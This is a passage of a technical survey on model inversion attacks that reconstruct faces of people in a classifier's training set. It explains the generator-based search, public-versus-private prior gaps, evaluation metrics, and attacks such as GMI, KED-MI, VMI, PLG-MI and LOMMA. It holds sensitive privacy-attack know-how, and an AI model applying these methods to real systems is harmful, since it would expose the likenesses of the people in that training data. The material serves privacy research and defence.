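# Model inversion attacks at high image resolution and the gap between public and private image priors

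## What a model inversion attack tries to recover

A model inversion attack is a privacy attack that uses a trained machine learning model to build pictures revealing what its training data looked like. The attacker either has the model or can query it. The target is usually a face recognition classifier, and the result is usually a synthetic portrait of someone in its training set. Most early demonstrations used face images of only 64 by 64 pixels and gave the attacker public images from the same collection as the private ones. They leave open whether the attack still works on classifiers that take images of about 224 by 224 pixels, and how much less effective it is when the attacker's public images differ from the private ones.

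Model inversion attacks can still succeed at high resolution, by the field's usual measure. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, reported success rates between 92% and 96% against three 224-pixel classifiers, using a ready-made image generator trained on portraits from Flickr. With a generator trained on faces from works of art, the rate fell from 94% to 75% against one of these classifiers, and from 83% to 37% against a classifier of the same design trained on a different set of celebrity photographs. Newer attacks score higher. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured 98.7% for one of them on an undefended classifier.

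A reconstruction can count as a success without looking like the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 27 attack set-ups by showing a multimodal language model each reconstruction next to real photographs and asking whether they showed the same person. The share of matches was below 80% in every set-up. For one Plug & Play attack that scored 91% by the usual method, it was 28%.

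### The attack as a search

A face classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers (3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 of them for a color picture at 224 pixels) and puts out one score for each person it has learned to recognize. These people are its classes, and the list is fixed. A classifier trained on 530 actors spreads its scores over those 530 even when the picture shows somebody else. The scores come from raw outputs called logits, which a final step, the softmax, turns into positive numbers that add up to 1:

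$$y_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{o_j}}$$

Here $o_c$ is the logit for class $c$, $y_c$ is the score for that class, and $C$ is the number of classes. Training adjusts the network's weights until photographs of person $c$ receive a high $y_c$.

Ordinary use runs from picture to score. The attacker runs it backwards, picking a class $c$ and looking for the image that the classifier scores highest for it:

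$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \mathcal{L}(T(x), c)$$

$T$ is the target classifier, the model under attack. The attacker has never seen its training images, which are the private data. $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that shrinks as $y_c$ grows, such as the cross-entropy $-\log y_c$. A neural network is differentiable, so an attacker who has its weights can compute how each pixel should change to raise $y_c$, adjust all the pixels slightly, and repeat.

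In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) showed that this works on small face classifiers. They trained three networks on 10,304-pixel black-and-white photographs of 40 people. Their algorithm starts from an all-black image and takes up to 5,000 gradient steps to reduce $1 - y_c$, stopping early once that value no longer improves. They then showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a reconstruction and five real photographs, and asked them to pick the person or say that the person was absent. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time and the most skilled of them close to 95%, compared with just under 20% for guessing.

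That simplest network had no hidden layers, so each class has one weight per input pixel, and the weights for person $c$ form a picture, $w_c$. The gradient of $\log y_c$ with respect to the image is $w_c - \sum_j y_j w_j$, the person's weight picture minus a score-weighted average of everybody's. Following this gradient from the black starting image adds the features that distinguish that person from the other 39. Because $\log y_c$ is a concave function of the pixels, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

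Reconstructions got worse as the networks got deeper. The attack recovered only a faint outline of a face from a network with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers it recovered a blur, even though Fredrikson and colleagues searched that network's compressed features instead of pixel space and cleaned up each candidate with a denoising and a sharpening filter.

### Why the search needs a generator

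The pixel search fails on modern deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran the 2015 algorithm against three deep face classifiers trained on 64-pixel images of 1,000 celebrities. The target classifiers put the resulting images in the right class, but a separate classifier, used as a check, recognized none of them as the intended person. The search had found images with high scores, as the formula specifies, but they were meaningless patterns.

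Almost every possible grid of pixels depicts nothing recognizable. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface (a manifold) inside the space of all pixel grids, and that nothing in a pixel search keeps $x$ on that surface. A deep classifier still assigns scores to images off the surface, and those scores are often very high.

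The attacker confines the search to plausible images by using a generator, a neural network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image. The attacker either trains the generator on public data or downloads one already trained on it. These public images come from the same broad domain as the private ones but show none of the target people. The generator usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones and so pushes the generator towards realism. To run the search, the attacker adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels. In the Plug & Play attack, the search covers 512 numbers, and a typical output is a plausible face. A model of plausible images used to confine a search in this way is called an image prior.

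Peng and colleagues worked out what the generator does to the gradient. Write $J$ for the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that records how each pixel responds to each entry of $z$. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to the latent vector is

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = J^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

and a small step of size $\eta$ in $z$ changes the image by about $-\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$. Every such change is a mixture of the columns of $J$, which are the directions in which the generator can move its picture. The rest of the gradient drops out. To see how much survives, they measured the cosine of the angle between the raw gradient and its projection onto those directions. A random vector would score about $\sqrt{k/d}$, with $k$ latent numbers and $d$ pixel values, and the gradients of normally trained classifiers scored only slightly higher. Most of the raw signal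 is therefore noise as far as faces are concerned, which fits the failure of the pixel search. The remainder is enough to work with: using a generator, Zhang and colleagues reached 28%, 44% and 46% on the three classifiers where the older method had scored zero.

Nearly all later attacks are variants of one objective. In the notation of Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, it reads

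$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{id}}(T(G(z)), c) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prior}}(z; G)$$

The generator maps a latent vector $z$ to an image $G(z)$, and the target classifier returns the scores $T(G(z))$ for that image. The identity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{id}}$ is small when the score for the target class $c$ is high. The prior term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prior}}$ penalizes images that look implausible, and $\gamma$ weights this penalty. The latent vector with the lowest total loss is $z^*$, and the reconstruction is $G(z^*)$.

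In the 2019 attack, the identity loss was $-\log y_c$ and the prior term was the negative of the discriminator's realism score. Struppek and colleagues left out the discriminator because it pulls every image towards the public data, and relied on the generator alone to keep images plausible.

The target classifier appears only in the identity loss, so all of the attack's information about the target person comes through that term. Skin texture, background and everything else that makes the picture convincing come from the public images. The 2026 work also tracked the search step by step on an undefended classifier. As the score for the target class rose, the reconstruction moved steadily closer to the nearest private photograph of that person, as measured in a network's internal features.

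### A likeness, not a copy

A model inversion attack normally tries to recover the characteristic look of a class, not a duplicate of any one training photograph. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a police sketch artist who works from information in the model instead of a witness's description. In their definition, each class $c$ has a distribution of features that people can recognize, such as hair color, wrinkles or the distance between the pupils. An ideal attack produces images whose features follow that distribution. Clothing, background and photographic style do not have to match.

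An attack probably can't recover an exact copy of a private image when the public images differ much from the private ones. A generator trained on Flickr portraits produces whole heads in front of a background, so if the private photographs are tight crops, there is likely no latent vector that reproduces one. The 2015 experiment already measured likeness rather than copying, since Mechanical Turk workers who chose correctly had recognized a person from photographs the network never trained on.

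For a face classifier this is still a breach of privacy, because each class is one person. The breach may be incomplete, since a classifier only has to learn what separates a person from the other classes, and features that do not help with that may not be recoverable. Struppek and colleagues also attacked dog breed classifiers, but only to test the method; they thought these attacks probably posed no privacy risk.

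Model inversion differs from three related attacks. Membership inference, the problem posed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), determines whether a given record was in the training set. Another attack rebuilds a face from a leaked embedding, the list of numbers that a recognition system stores for one person. A third extracts memorized training pictures from models that generate images. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group model inversion with membership inference and training data extraction because all three work back from a model to its data.

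### Access, datasets and measures

Attacks assume different levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the output scores, and with label-only access, only the predicted class. Fredrikson and colleagues considered online services where a model's owner decides whether customers may download it or only send queries. They calculated that estimating a gradient numerically takes about two queries per pixel. At 70 milliseconds a query, a single reconstruction from either of their larger networks would have taken 50 to 80 days. Recovering a face from labels alone seemed impossible to them. Researchers have since built attacks that do this, though Torp and colleagues note that tests of black-box and label-only attacks have mostly used low-resolution images.

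Experiments usually use two collections of celebrity photographs as private data. CelebA contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and the target classifier is typically trained on images of 1,000 of those people. FaceScrub covers 530 actors and actresses. It is distributed as a list of links, and Struppek and colleagues could obtain only 37,878 of the original 106,863 images. A significant share of the images they obtained were mislabeled or had low resolution.

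Among the public datasets, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) has 70,000 portraits at 1024 by 1024 pixels, showing whole heads and backgrounds. MetFaces has 1,336 faces, all from works of art and most of them light-skinned. Some experiments instead split one dataset by identity, so that some people in CelebA are private and the others public. This is called the same-distribution setting. Using FFHQ or MetFaces creates a prior gap, which is a difference between the distribution of the public images used to build the prior and that of the private images.

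The standard measure of success is attack accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers train a second network, the evaluation classifier, on the same private data and count the share of reconstructions that it assigns to the intended person. This network must differ from the target because a reconstruction may exploit quirks specific to the target classifier. Ho and colleagues dispute whether using a different network is a sufficient safeguard. Papers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a reconstruction as correct if the intended person is among the evaluation classifier's five highest-scoring identities.

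Feature distance is the distance between a network's internal features for a reconstruction and those for the nearest private image of the target class. The 2019 paper uses the same name for the distance to the class average, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. With FaceNet, a general face recognition network, two photographs of the same person in FaceScrub are 0.63 apart on average. The best Plug & Play reconstructions came within about 0.68 of the nearest private photograph.

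The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. A standard network extracts features from every image, and the formula compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower means closer. Applied to the datasets themselves, it gives a rough size for the prior gap:

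| Public images | FID to CelebA | FID to FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| MetFaces | 93.6 | 104.3 |

The FID between CelebA and FaceScrub is only 21.5. FID is less useful for scoring attacks than for comparing datasets. Some earlier papers computed it only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier had accepted, so an attack with few successes could still get a good score. Reproducing the full range of ages, lighting and weather in the private photographs also improves FID, but an attacker who wants to know what somebody looks like doesn't need that range.

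## Why the attacker's public images should differ from the private ones

Chen, Kahla and colleagues ran a typical same-distribution experiment in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020). They used 30,027 CelebA images of 1,000 people as private data and drew 30,000 public images at random from the remaining identities. They cropped both sets at the center, which removed most of the background, and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. Zhang and colleagues had used much the same split in 2019. By 2023 this split was so common that *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* called it the "standard setting".

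No person appears in both halves, so the public images contain nothing specific to the targets. Zhang and colleagues checked this by generating faces from the public data alone, without the target classifier, and those faces had an attack accuracy of 0%.

The attacker does get nearly everything else. Both halves were aligned, cropped and resized in the same way, and both show celebrities picked by the same procedure, in photographs with the same range of lighting and sharpness. A generator trained on the public half therefore learns to generate faces at the scale and position the classifier was trained on, which a real attacker would have to guess. The number of public images matters much less. When Zhang and colleagues cut the public half from 1,000 people to 100, attack accuracy fell by at most seven percentage points.

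Even this setting leaves a detectable gap. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, compared public and private sets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are private images, $y$ and $y'$ are public ones, and $k$ measures the similarity of two images. The value is zero for identical distributions and grows as images resemble their own set more than the other. Given enough samples, a test based on this measure could distinguish even the two parts of CelebA, which shows that a gap exists but not that it is large. The 2024 paper attributes this gap to the lack of shared identities.

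### A scale of prior gaps

Splitting one dataset into public and private images creates the smallest prior gap in common use. In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker even more information by also providing a blurred or partly masked photograph of the target.

The gap is larger when the public images come from another photograph collection, usually FFHQ. Its face photographs are sharper, more uniform in quality and less tightly cropped than those in CelebA or FaceScrub. *Trap-MID* (2024), which proposes a defense, treats the shift from CelebA to FFHQ as slight, while Chen and colleagues consider it large.

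The next difference is one of medium, as with the artworks in MetFaces. MetFaces is also small and contains few dark-skinned faces, so a poor result with it can't be attributed to the medium alone. Struppek and colleagues found that attacks using MetFaces revealed the features of some people but failed for others, and they suspected that the dataset's lack of variety was the cause.

At the far end, the attacker has no images from the domain at all. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that sorts attacks by the data they need, place the 2015 pixel search here, along with three later methods:

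- DeepDream adds penalties that favor the smoothness of natural images.
- DeepInversion uses the batch normalization layers found in many networks. These layers store statistics of the training images' internal features, and the attacker searches for images that reproduce them.
- Bias-Rec relies on a theorem under which a network's final weights are a combination of its gradients at individual training images, so that an attacker can solve for the images. The theorem covers only certain networks trained on two classes.

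*Model Inversion Attacks*, a broad survey (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2024), treats inversion without any prior knowledge as a limiting case, since even the earliest studies usually relied on some outside information.

By FID, FFHQ is closer than MetFaces to both private datasets, but FID is not a reliable measure of distance in general. Struppek and colleagues measured an FID of 44 between the dog pictures used to train their generator and those used to train their breed classifiers, well below the 78 between FFHQ and FaceScrub. They still judged the dog datasets to be much further apart, because one contains frontal portraits and the other whole scenes. A close dataset can also train a bad generator. FaceScrub is closer to CelebA than FFHQ is by FID, yet both attacks that Chen and colleagues tried on a CelebA classifier did worse with FaceScrub as public data. They suggest that its low resolution,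 bad lighting and partly visible faces may be the reason. They had also cropped FFHQ, which removes some of the difference that the FID reflects, so distance also depends on how the attacker prepares the public data.

### Label shift, covariate shift and the ideal attack

Struppek and colleagues separate two ways in which public and private data can differ. Write $P(X)$ for the distribution of images and $P(C)$ for the distribution of classes, with subscripts for the data behind the target classifier and the data behind the prior. Earlier attacks assumed

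$$P(X_{\text{target}}) \approx P(X_{\text{prior}}), \qquad P(C_{\text{target}}) \neq P(C_{\text{prior}})$$

Label shift means that the public and private images show different people but are the same kind of picture. Under covariate shift, the pictures themselves also differ in framing, style or medium, so $P(X_{\text{target}}) \neq P(X_{\text{prior}})$. Splitting CelebA by identity produces almost only label shift. Replacing the public half with FFHQ adds covariate shift.

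Label shift alone can make an attack fail, as Chen and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only 5 to 9. When the target was a 0, the 2019 attack tended to produce a 6, the nearest shape its generator could make. The target classifier labeled the 6 as a 0 because it had not been trained on 6s, but an evaluation classifier trained on all ten digits did not. The attack's accuracy averaged 8% over the five private digits. Chen and colleagues' own attack reached 68% with the same public digits by using the target classifier's scores to train the generator. A generator trained on faces is less likely to fail so completely, since any two faces have more in common than a 0 and a 7, but the same problem could occur for someone with unusual features.

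The definition of an ideal attack specifies how much has to match. Write $\mathcal{F}(X)$ for the distribution of recognizable features in the private images, $\mathcal{F}_c$ for the same distribution within class $c$, and $\tilde{X}$ for the public images. Given an ideal classifier, an ideal generator and

$$\mathcal{F}(\tilde{X}) \approx \mathcal{F}(X)$$

a search with a suitable loss finds images whose features follow $\mathcal{F}_c$. The definition doesn't require $P(\tilde{X}) \approx P(X)$. Public photographs may differ in style, provided that they cover the same range of faces.

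By this standard, MetFaces' narrow range of faces is harmful, whereas FFHQ's backgrounds are harmless in principle. Zhou and colleagues likewise list incomplete coverage of the private identities as a recurring failure, separate from a general mismatch of the prior. The definition depends heavily on what counts as a "suitable loss". A search for the highest score favors whatever best distinguishes a person from the other classes, which may not be how that person usually looks.

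### Four causes of degradation

According to Struppek and colleagues, real attacks fall short of the ideal for four reasons, one of which is distribution shift. Shift harms attacks because a real classifier, unlike an ideal one, also reacts to style, so an unfamiliar kind of picture disturbs its scores. Attacks also fall short because the generator can't generate every face and the classifier may have learned only part of what a person looks like.

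The search can also stop in a poor local minimum. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the target class's logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_c} = y_c - 1$$

which shrinks towards zero as the score $y_c$ approaches 1. Once the classifier is confident, the picture hardly changes. A beard that happened to be on the random starting face can survive to the end, whether or not the target has one.

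Finally, neural networks give high scores to some misleading images, and using a generator does not rule these out. Struppek and colleagues deliberately produced one such face by distribution shift, one by a poor local minimum and one by an overlarge step size. The target classifier gave all three a score close to 1.0 for the same person, though none of them had that person's features. When the faces were randomly cropped and resized, their average scores fell to nearly zero. The researchers picked each face by hand from a set of eight, so the demonstration shows that such failures occur but not how often. An attacker with no photograph of the target can't recognize these failures from the ordinary score.

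These causes also affect one another. When accuracy falls after a change of public data, part of the drop may come from a weaker generator or a harder search rather than from the difference between the public and private images itself.

### A whole-head generator and a tightly cropped classifier

Suppose the private photographs are tight face crops of 224 by 224 pixels, with the pupils about 70 pixels apart. The attacker uses a downloaded generator, trained on FFHQ, that produces whole heads at 1024 by 1024 pixels with the pupils, say, 250 pixels apart. Shrinking the output to 224 pixels puts the pupils only $250 \times 224/1024 \approx 55$ pixels apart. The classifier therefore receives a face smaller than those it was trained on, surrounded by hair, collar and background that its training images never contained. The search also receives gradients for these surroundings, so it can raise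 the score by altering details unrelated to the person.

Struppek and colleagues cut out the central 800 by 800 pixels before shrinking the image. The pupils in the example are then $250 \times 224/800 = 70$ pixels apart, as in the private photographs. The crop discards 39% of the picture's area. Those pixels no longer affect the score, so the outer hair and background that still appear in the finished portrait are not evidence about the target. Leaving out the crop lowered attack accuracy from 94% to 84% in one of their tests.

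The repair assumes that the attacker knows roughly how the private images look. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker without that knowledge could try several settings and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues made a similar repair to PubFig83, a public set of images of 83 people, by rotating each face until the eyes were level and cropping away the background. This recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the accuracy lost by switching from CelebA. Differences in framing are thus fairly easy to remove, but cropping can't add kinds of faces that the public data lack.

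### How realistic the attacker should be

The main argument for a prior gap is that private data are by definition unavailable to the attacker. An attacker who knows only that a classifier recognizes faces cannot directly check whether a public collection resembles its training set, and Peng and colleagues (2024) conclude that close matches are hard to collect. A generator trained on FFHQ, by contrast, is free to download. In *Breaking the Black-Box*, Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024) similarly criticize earlier black-box attacks for assuming that the prior and the target classifier followed the same distribution.

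The choice of public data can also change how effective a defense appears. In *Trap-MID*, two older defenses were vulnerable when the public images came from CelebA, but with FFHQ they reduced a strong attack's accuracy from 89% to below 70%.

However, a determined attacker might do better than a general-purpose download. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, argue that anyone who knows a classifier's task can easily gather related images from open datasets or by crawling the web. Their claim and that of Peng and colleagues are partly about different things, since related datasets are easy to find but closely matching ones are not. How hard it is to find a close match depends on the target. For a classifier of celebrities, the low FID between CelebA and FaceScrub suggests that separately assembled collections can be quite similar.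 An attacker would probably find it harder to match photographs from one company's entrance cameras.

It is also odd to insist on realistic assumptions about the public images while giving the attacker the classifier's weights. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, describe the usual high-resolution attacker as having white-box access, substantial public data and a generator. Liu and colleagues call full access impractical, and Kahla and colleagues consider attacks that see only predicted labels more realistic. Struppek and colleagues reply that models leak, and that a malicious cloud provider could copy one. Their example is a phone's face recognition model that thieves obtain without any information about its owner. An attacker could therefore plausibly have the weights without the private photographs, but this covers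 only some of the attackers a model's owner might worry about.

The most serious objection is that privacy tests should use a strong attacker. Smith and colleagues point out that a successful attack gives a lower bound on worst-case exposure, while a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. For one defended classifier, attack accuracy rose from 10.5% to 69.2% when they changed the loss and the step size but kept the same generator. A badly matched generator can also hide leakage. Good results against an attacker with FFHQ therefore show little about how a defense would perform against an attacker with images closer to the private ones.

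Despite this objection, testing only in the same-distribution setting is not enough. Those tests estimate what a well-placed attacker could extract, while experiments with FFHQ or MetFaces estimate what an attacker with ordinary resources could extract. High accuracy for the well-placed attacker does not show that the ordinary one would succeed. A test of a defense should therefore include the closest public data available, and a claim about practical danger needs public data that differ from the private set.

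The size of the difference may matter less when the attacker starts from a leaked embedding. *DiffMI* (2025) rebuilds faces from such embeddings using a fixed generator, and matching the generator's training data to the attacked domain brought only marginal gains and sometimes slight losses. An embedding describes one particular face, so the attacker may need a well-matched prior less than someone working from a class score. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing attacks of any kind report how closely the public data match the private data, along with the attacker's access to the model, the number of queries and the resources needed to train the generator.

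## Attacks designed for 64-pixel faces

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers published five white-box methods that became standard for attacking 64-pixel face classifiers: GMI, KED-MI, VMI, PLG-MI and LOMMA. The first four are complete attacks that each train a generator on public faces and search its latent space in a different way. LOMMA is an add-on that changes the loss used in the search. In 2025, Peng and colleagues still used GMI and KED-MI with LOMMA, as well as PLG-MI, in their 64-pixel experiments, but switched to Plug & Play for 224 pixels.

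Researchers usually test these attacks on the CelebA split described above. Their usual targets are VGG16 and ResNet-152, which are general image networks, and face.evoLVe, which is built for face recognition.

### GMI

Generative model inversion (GMI) is the 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues. The attacker needs the target classifier's weights and a set of public faces, which can be unlabeled. The generator and discriminator train against each other in the usual way, with one addition. Training also increases a diversity term

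$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}\right]$$

where $F$ gives the target classifier's internal features for an image. If different latent vectors all led to nearly the same features, the classifier's scores could not guide the search. The diversity term spreads the features out, and it makes even this early generator depend slightly on the target.

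The search then minimizes the identity loss plus a realism loss based on the discriminator's score, with the identity loss weighted 100 times as heavily. The attacker takes 1,500 gradient steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss. The generator is small, with one fully connected layer, four upsampling layers and two ordinary convolutions.

The 44% reported earlier for GMI was against a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA. Later researchers got lower figures for the same attack and type of network, such as Chen and colleagues' 32%. Chen and colleagues averaged the results from all five starting points, while Zhang and colleagues kept only the best one, which may explain part of the difference.

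### KED-MI

Chen and colleagues gave the target classifier a much larger part in training the generator. In their attack, knowledge-enriched distributional model inversion (KED-MI), the attacker runs every public image through the target classifier and records the scores as soft labels. The people in the public images don't belong to any of the classifier's classes, but the scores still indicate which private people each face resembles by the classifier's measure.

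The discriminator has $C+1$ outputs, one for each private person and one for generated images. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{C} T_k(x) \log p_D(k \mid x)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $T_k(x)$ is the target's score for person $k$, $p_D(k \mid x)$ is the discriminator's own score for that person, and $D(x)$ is the probability it gives to the image being real. The last two terms teach it to detect generated images. The first term teaches it to reproduce the soft labels, which requires the features that the target uses to tell people apart. The generator learns to match real images in the discriminator's internal features, so it tends to preserve those same details. A small extra term favors faces that the target assigns confidently to one person.

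KED-MI also changes the search so that the attacker looks for a distribution of latent vectors, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The attacker adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for 1,500 steps to reduce the average identity and realism losses. Drawing new values of $\epsilon$ then gives more faces of the same person.

The attack reached 81% against ResNet-152 on CelebA. Chen and colleagues also tested the changes separately on VGG16, where GMI scored 21%. Using only soft labels raised this to 35%, using only the search for a distribution raised it to 47%, and the full method reached 72%.

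KED-MI depends heavily on the amount of public data. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) found in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* that its accuracy against face.evoLVe fell from 81% to 58% with a tenth of the public images. GMI lost at most seven percentage points in the similar test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. However, GMI started that test at 78% accuracy against VGG16, compared with 28% when it had only public images, so the attacker probably also had a partly masked photograph of the target.

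### VMI

Variational model inversion (VMI) makes the distribution of faces the starting point. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, define the attacker's goal as finding a distribution $q(x)$ close to $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of private images of person $c$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By Bayes' rule,

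$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p(x \mid c)) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\log p(c \mid x)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p(x)) + \log p(c)$$

The first term on the right is the identity loss averaged over $q$, where the target classifier provides $p(c \mid x)$. The second term keeps $q$ close to the overall distribution of private images. The third term does not depend on $q$.

The attacker does not know $p(x)$. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a "common generator", meaning that a generator trained on public images can also produce close matches to the private ones, though perhaps in different proportions. The attacker can then work with latent vectors and minimize

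$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[-\log T_c(G(z))] + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I))$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is the standard Gaussian from which the generator normally draws its latent vectors. With $\gamma = 0$, the best solution is the single highest-scoring face. A very large $\gamma$ gives ordinary public faces with no information about the target. Any positive $\gamma$ prevents $q$ from shrinking to a single point. KED-MI has no such term, and Wang and colleagues argue that in theory its distribution collapses, although Chen and colleagues show samples with varied poses, expressions and hair.

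The common-generator assumption limits how large the prior gap can be. The assumption is plausible when public and private images differ only in whom they show. It fails in the earlier example, where the generator produces whole heads but the photographs are tightly cropped, unless the attacker crops the generator's output.

VMI uses StyleGAN, a more capable generator that takes a separate latent vector at each layer. For each person, the attacker fits a distribution over the latent vectors at each of the generator's ten layers. Wang and colleagues used either Gaussians or normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn Gaussian noise into more complicated distributions.

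VMI with flows reached 58% against a ResNet-34 trained on CelebA, using $\gamma = 0$, which switches off the KL term. The score fell to 55% at $\gamma = 0.001$ and 39% at $\gamma = 0.1$. Much of the method's success comes from StyleGAN, since a simpler generator reached at most 37% with flows. The 58% isn't directly comparable with KED-MI's 81%, because this ResNet-34 recognized only 69% of held-out photographs. VMI scored 90% against a face recognition network that recognized 96% of the same photographs.

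### PLG-MI

GMI and KED-MI search for each person in a latent space that mixes everyone's features. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* proposes dividing this space by person before the search. In this attack, called PLG-MI, the attacker scores all the public images with the target classifier and picks the 30 highest-scoring images for each private person. The attacker then uses that person's class number as the pseudo-label for those images. The people in them often share the target's gender, hair color and skin tone, but are clearly not the target.

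The attacker uses these 30,000 labeled images to train a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class number as well as a latent vector. An added loss penalizes generated faces that the target classifier does not assign to the requested class. The attacker applies random changes such as crops, flips and rotations before scoring each face, so patterns that depend on exact pixel positions are less likely to succeed.

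PLG-MI also replaces cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes as the classifier becomes confident, with a max-margin loss on the logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MM}} = -o_c + \max_{j \neq c} o_j$$

The gradient of the loss is always $-1$ with respect to the target person's logit and $+1$ with respect to the highest other logit, however high the target's score already is. The search takes 600 steps from each of five starting points and averages the loss over two randomly altered copies of each face.

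The attack's accuracy against ResNet-152 on CelebA rounded to 100%. The paper calls the same-distribution setting "too easy" for this attack and focuses on other public datasets. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can no longer show whether a newer attack is better.

### LOMMA

GMI, KED-MI and VMI all use the cross-entropy identity loss. Nguyen and colleagues kept the generators from these attacks and changed only this loss. Their method, LOMMA, combines logit maximization with model augmentation.

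Cross-entropy falls when the target person's logit rises, but it also falls when everyone else's logits drop. A reconstruction can therefore achieve a low loss by looking unlike the other people in the training set without looking much like the target. LOMMA uses only the target person's logit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{logit}} = -o_c + \lambda \lVert p - p_{\mathrm{reg}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $p$ is the vector of features in the classifier's last hidden layer, and $o_c$ is the product of $p$ with the weights for person $c$. The attacker draws $p_{\mathrm{reg}}$ from a Gaussian fitted to the features of 5,000 public images. The penalty stops the search from raising the logit by making $p$ larger.

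Unlike LOMMA's loss, PLG-MI's still includes the largest logit among the other identities. Both losses avoid the softmax and its vanishing gradient, which may explain some of LOMMA's improvement whether or not the argument about likeness is correct.

Model augmentation addresses reconstructions that fit quirks of the target classifier. Nguyen and colleagues found that 27% of 1,500 KED-MI reconstructions made against ResNet-152 had a low identity loss on that network but a high one on a VGG16 trained on the same people. An attacker wouldn't normally have that second classifier, so LOMMA trains three surrogate networks on public images to reproduce the target's outputs, and averages the identity loss over the target and the surrogates.

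LOMMA raised KED-MI's accuracy against ResNet-152 on CelebA from 81% to 93%. Logit maximization alone reached 92%, and the surrogates alone reached 85%. LOMMA also raised GMI's accuracy from 31% to 82% without changing its generator, so GMI's low scores at 64 pixels were due more to its loss than to its small generator.

### What each attack costs

The search times below are from Nguyen and colleagues, who did not time PLG-MI. They timed GMI and KED-MI on one model of graphics card and VMI on another.

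| Attack | Networks trained before the search | New training for a new target? | Search time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | GAN | Only if the diversity term is used | 19 seconds |
| KED-MI | GAN with soft labels | Yes | 4 seconds |
| KED-MI with LOMMA | The same GAN and three surrogates | Yes | 7 seconds |
| VMI | StyleGAN | No, but each person needs new distributions | 3.6 hours |
| PLG-MI | Conditional GAN | Yes, if the target has different classes | Not timed |

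At this rate, attacking all 1,000 people with VMI would take about five months on one graphics card. Struppek and colleagues measured two hours per person with flows and 35 minutes with Gaussians, using different hardware and a 256-pixel generator. *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, reports that most attacks take around 100 seconds per class and that VMI takes far longer. Its VMI tests therefore covered only 100 classes at low resolution.

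### Why these attacks might need small images or a close prior

*Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024) describes GMI, KED-MI, PLG-MI and LOMMA as designed specifically for 64-pixel targets, but this does not establish whether or why they fail on larger images. In a test by Struppek and colleagues at 224 pixels, with FFHQ as public data, GMI scored 13% and KED-MI 6%, but the test changed both the image size and the public data. Four design choices could explain the low scores.

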